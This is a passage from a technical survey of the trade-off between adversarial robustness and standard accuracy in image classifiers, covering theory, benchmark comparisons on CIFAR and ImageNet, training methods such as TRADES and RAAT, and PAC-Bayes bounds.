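| 5 | 18.3% | 49.4% |

As λ increases, each point of reduction in robust error adds more test error. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increases test error by 4.3 points and reduces robust error by 18.2 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases test error by another 5.3 points but reduces robust error by only 6.0 points. On MNIST, the same sweep, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, lowers standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point and reduces robust error from 8.9% to 4.4%.

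The sweep covers one training method, and a better method can reduce both test error and robust error. With λ = 1, a 34-layer WideResNet had a test error of 11.4% and a robust error of 50.9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 12.7% and 53.0% under the same attack. Both had more than twice the test error of an ordinary network of the same design, which was 4.7%. These measurements predate AutoAttack, so the true robust errors are probably higher.

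### How far apart are the classes?

A trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable only if the classes overlap or lie very close together. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether they do in four data sets by finding the closest pair of training images with different labels in each. They used ℓ∞ distance, with colour values between 0 and 1.

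| Data set | Usual size limit ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than 2ε, so no image is within ε of two images with different labels. This is also true on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the larger limit that many other experiments use.

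Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier exists if the classes are at least 2ε apart. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. A perturbed cat photograph is at most ε from the cat class and at least ε from every other class, so the cat class is still the nearest, except when the distances tie at exactly ε.

This classifier requires knowledge of every possible cat photograph. With a finite training set, a new cat may be closer to a dog than to any of the training cats. The table also covers only the images collected, and in high dimensions even overlapping classes can look well separated. If we drew 60,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the closest pair with different labels would be about 4.4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 36 times 2ε. Yet no classifier for that task is both very accurate and robust. The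 measurements of Yang and colleagues therefore show that the test sets don't force a trade-off, but they are only weak evidence about the distribution the images came from.

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of standard accuracy to current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation. The most robust methods they tested had large gaps between training and test accuracy, both with and without an attack. Adding dropout to TRADES and to a related method narrowed the gaps and improved both kinds of test accuracy on the two data sets they tried.

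Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the Bayes error places a fundamental limit on certified robust accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest test error any classifier could achieve, and it is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. For example, a photograph of an animal's back could show a cat or a dog. Requiring the same label throughout a neighbourhood spreads each label over nearby inputs, which blurs the classes together and can only increase the Bayes error.

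Zhang and Sun's clearest example is Moons, an artificial task with two crescent-shaped classes whose distribution is known exactly. Blurring this distribution over changes of up to 0.15 raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. They calculate that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 85.72%. Their certified network reached 84.24%. Its standard accuracy was 89.66%, compared with 91.23% for an ordinary network.

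For CIFAR-10, Zhang and Sun calculate a limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 2/255, while the best published result had reached 62.84% by 2023. This limit is much less reliable because nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. They estimated it with kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a cloud of similar ones, and these clouds can overlap even where the real classes don't. The leading network in the robustness ranking withstands the known attacks on 73.7% of test images at 8/255, a perturbation size four times as large. Unless those attacks miss many harmful perturbations, 67.49% is too low to be a limit for all classifiers.

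*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) gives a more favourable result for small perturbations. It compares the best robust classifier with the best ordinary one on two-class tasks, allowing decision boundaries of any shape. If the best ordinary boundary is smooth, the robust boundary's distance from it is at most proportional to ε. If the ordinary boundary has corners, the distance is at most proportional to √ε. The proof assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary.

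Close to the best boundary, both classes are almost equally likely, so moving the boundary a small distance w increases the test error roughly in proportion to w². If the boundary is smooth, halving ε therefore cuts the upper bound on the extra test error to a quarter.

Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers, such as linear ones. The size of the attack explains the difference better. Flexibility can't explain it, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers all classifiers. In the task with 10,000 weak features, a shift of 0.06 per feature has a Euclidean length of 6, equal to the distance between the two classes' average weak features. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, consider perturbations that are small compared with the structure of the task.

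They also prove a version for finite training sets, but it needs on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where d is the number of input dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For two dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is between a thousand and a million examples. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, it is at least 10⁴⁶⁰⁸ at the same ε.

### Limited data as a cause

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy even if a perfect classifier exists and every training label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan et al., 2020) explains this with linear regression. When there are too few examples, many rules fit them, and adding perturbed examples changes which rule training selects.

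Suppose the output depends on two inputs with true coefficients 0 and 10, and the original examples contain no information about either coefficient. The smallest coefficients that fit the data are therefore both 0. We then add one correct example, in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 10. The smallest coefficients that fit are now 5 and 5. If the inputs have variances of 1 and 0.01 in new data, adding this example raises the mean squared error from 1 to 25.25.

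Robust self-training corrects this with unlabelled data. An ordinary model labels the extra inputs, and the robust model is trained to match those labels as closely as possible while fitting the perturbed examples. In the regression example, one input varies much more than the other in the unlabelled data, so changing its coefficient moves the predictions further from those labels. The method produces coefficients of about 0.1 and 9.9, and the error falls to 0.01. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression this method achieves the best possible robust error without increasing the standard error. On CIFAR-10, it had lower standard and robust error than adversarial training for every size of labelled training set they tried.

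*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a similar problem in one dimension. Ordinary training can fit the data with a straight line, which takes only a few points to learn. The robust solution has to be flat around each input, so it looks like a staircase, and learning every step takes many more. The loss in standard accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and robust self-training mostly eliminated it.

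Tsipras and colleagues saw a different trend with images. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added images and eventually became a loss. If limited data were the only cause of this loss, it should shrink with enough images, but the standard training sets may be too small to show it.

### How large is the loss in practice?

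*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the typical ℓ∞ perturbation that fools a network is 0.046 at 60% accuracy and 0.016 at 80%. This comparison doesn't isolate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the networks also differed in design.

Bunzel made a more direct comparison in July 2026, using the 186 robust networks from RobustBench. For each network, he looked up the standard accuracy of an ordinary network with the same or a similar design. The table shows the robust networks' average drop in standard accuracy, in percentage points.

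| Ranking | Robust networks | Mean standard accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches | Loss against best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.59 | 7.92 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.50 | 4.04 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.47 | 13.96 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.52 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

Two networks had no match, and 94 of the other 184 had only an approximate one, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for their exact design. For instance, Bunzel compared the 70-layer WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8. The column for exact matches excludes such cases, which leaves only 10 networks on CIFAR-100. The paper's tables are also more reliable than its figure captions, one of which states that no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% standard accuracy.

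The 17.47-point loss for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too high. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel reports a loss of 20.21 points, which implies that the matched network had an accuracy of 95.34%. He uses the same figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. The average of 13.96 points from exact matches is therefore a better estimate, although it comes from few networks.

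Other choices make the loss in accuracy look smaller. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR networks in the ℓ∞ rankings were trained on additional data, while the matched ordinary networks generally were not. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with an older recipe, although more accurate versions exist. This may be why one robust ImageNet network is 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary match.

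The averages also include many old methods. On ImageNet, the mean standard accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ ranking average 93.7% standard accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network.

Kumano found a similar drop in standard accuracy for Transformers that learn new two-class image tasks from examples. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, while robust accuracy rose by 38.6 points.

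### Reducing the loss

More data has helped most. The leading CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained on 500 million generated images, has a test error of 6.3%, compared with 4.0% for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 trained on the original 50,000 images. This gap of 2.3 points may understate how much robustness reduces accuracy, because the adversarially trained network had about 10,000 times as many images and the ordinary network might also improve with more.

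Another approach is to combine the predictions of a robust network and an ordinary one. Suppose the robust network has 60% of the weight. If it gives "cat" a probability of 90% on an attacked photograph, "cat" gets at least 54% overall, even if the attack makes the ordinary network give it 0%. On an unaltered photograph, the robust network may give "cat" only 45%, but an ordinary network that gives it 100% raises the total to 67%. This works best when the robust network's confidence is high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones.

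MixedNUTS, a 2024 method of this kind, has a standard accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10. According to Bunzel, this is the highest in the ℓ∞ ranking and 4.27 points below the best ordinary network. Its robust error is higher than the leader's 26.3%, so it does not improve on the leader in both measures.

Changes to the training objective have brought smaller gains. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a method called RAAT, which is based on a finding about training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation a tenth of the usual size could fool the network. Reducing the perturbations on these images hardly affected robustness and could improve standard accuracy. Reducing them on other images made the network much less robust.

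RAAT therefore uses weaker perturbations for images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it, then attacks both copies and blends the results. The network's prediction for this blend has to match a blend of its predictions for the unattacked copies.

The table compares RAAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255. ReBAT (2023) and RPAT (2025) are strong earlier methods, and the last row shows ReBAT with RAAT's changes added.

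| Network | Training | Test error | Measured robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 17.1% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 20.3% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-18 | RAAT | 16.3% | 52.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard adversarial | 12.5% | 49.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 14.7% | 48.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RAAT | 12.5% | 48.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 17.9% | 49.3% |
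| PreActResNet-18 | RPAT | 17.7% | 49.3% |
| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT with RAAT | 17.2% | 48.4% |

RAAT lowers both errors of the ResNet-18 by only about one point each. The wider network does better on both even with standard adversarial training. An ordinary ResNet-18 has a test error of about 7.0%, so the one trained with RAAT is still more than nine points worse. Gains were also small on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, where adding RAAT to ReBAT lowered the test error of a PreActResNet-18 from 43.9% to 43.1% and its robust error from 72.4% to 71.9%.

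### How the trade-off affects bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound on robust error also bounds test error, because robust error is always at least as large. But robust error includes the boundary error, so even a tight bound on it can be far above test error. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, a bound on robust error with no slack would be at least 26.3%, more than four times the test error.

A larger ε raises both the complexity term and the training term of a robust bound. In the weight-norm bound of Xiao and colleagues, the complexity term rises only slightly if the norms and margins stay the same. The training term can rise much more, because a stronger attacker pushes more training images across the decision boundary or below the required margin. In the inverted PAC-Bayes form, the same divergence also adds more percentage points to the bound when the training error is higher, as in the earlier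 worked example.

With randomised smoothing, more noise (a larger σ) allows a larger certified radius but raises the test error. Choosing σ to get the lowest robust bound at a large radius may therefore give a network that is much worse on unaltered images.

In the task with alternating intervals, choosing by the robust bound would select a classifier that is wrong half the time over one with no test error. The first classifier always gives the same label. It can be fixed in advance, so its divergence is zero, and with 60,000 examples and 95% confidence its inverted robust bound is about 50.9%, less than one percentage point above its true robust error. The second classifier follows every interval, and any valid bound on its robust error must be 100%.

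Computing a separate bound on test error for the same posterior would show this loss of standard accuracy. Dividing δ equally between the two bounds adds only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the complexity term of each.
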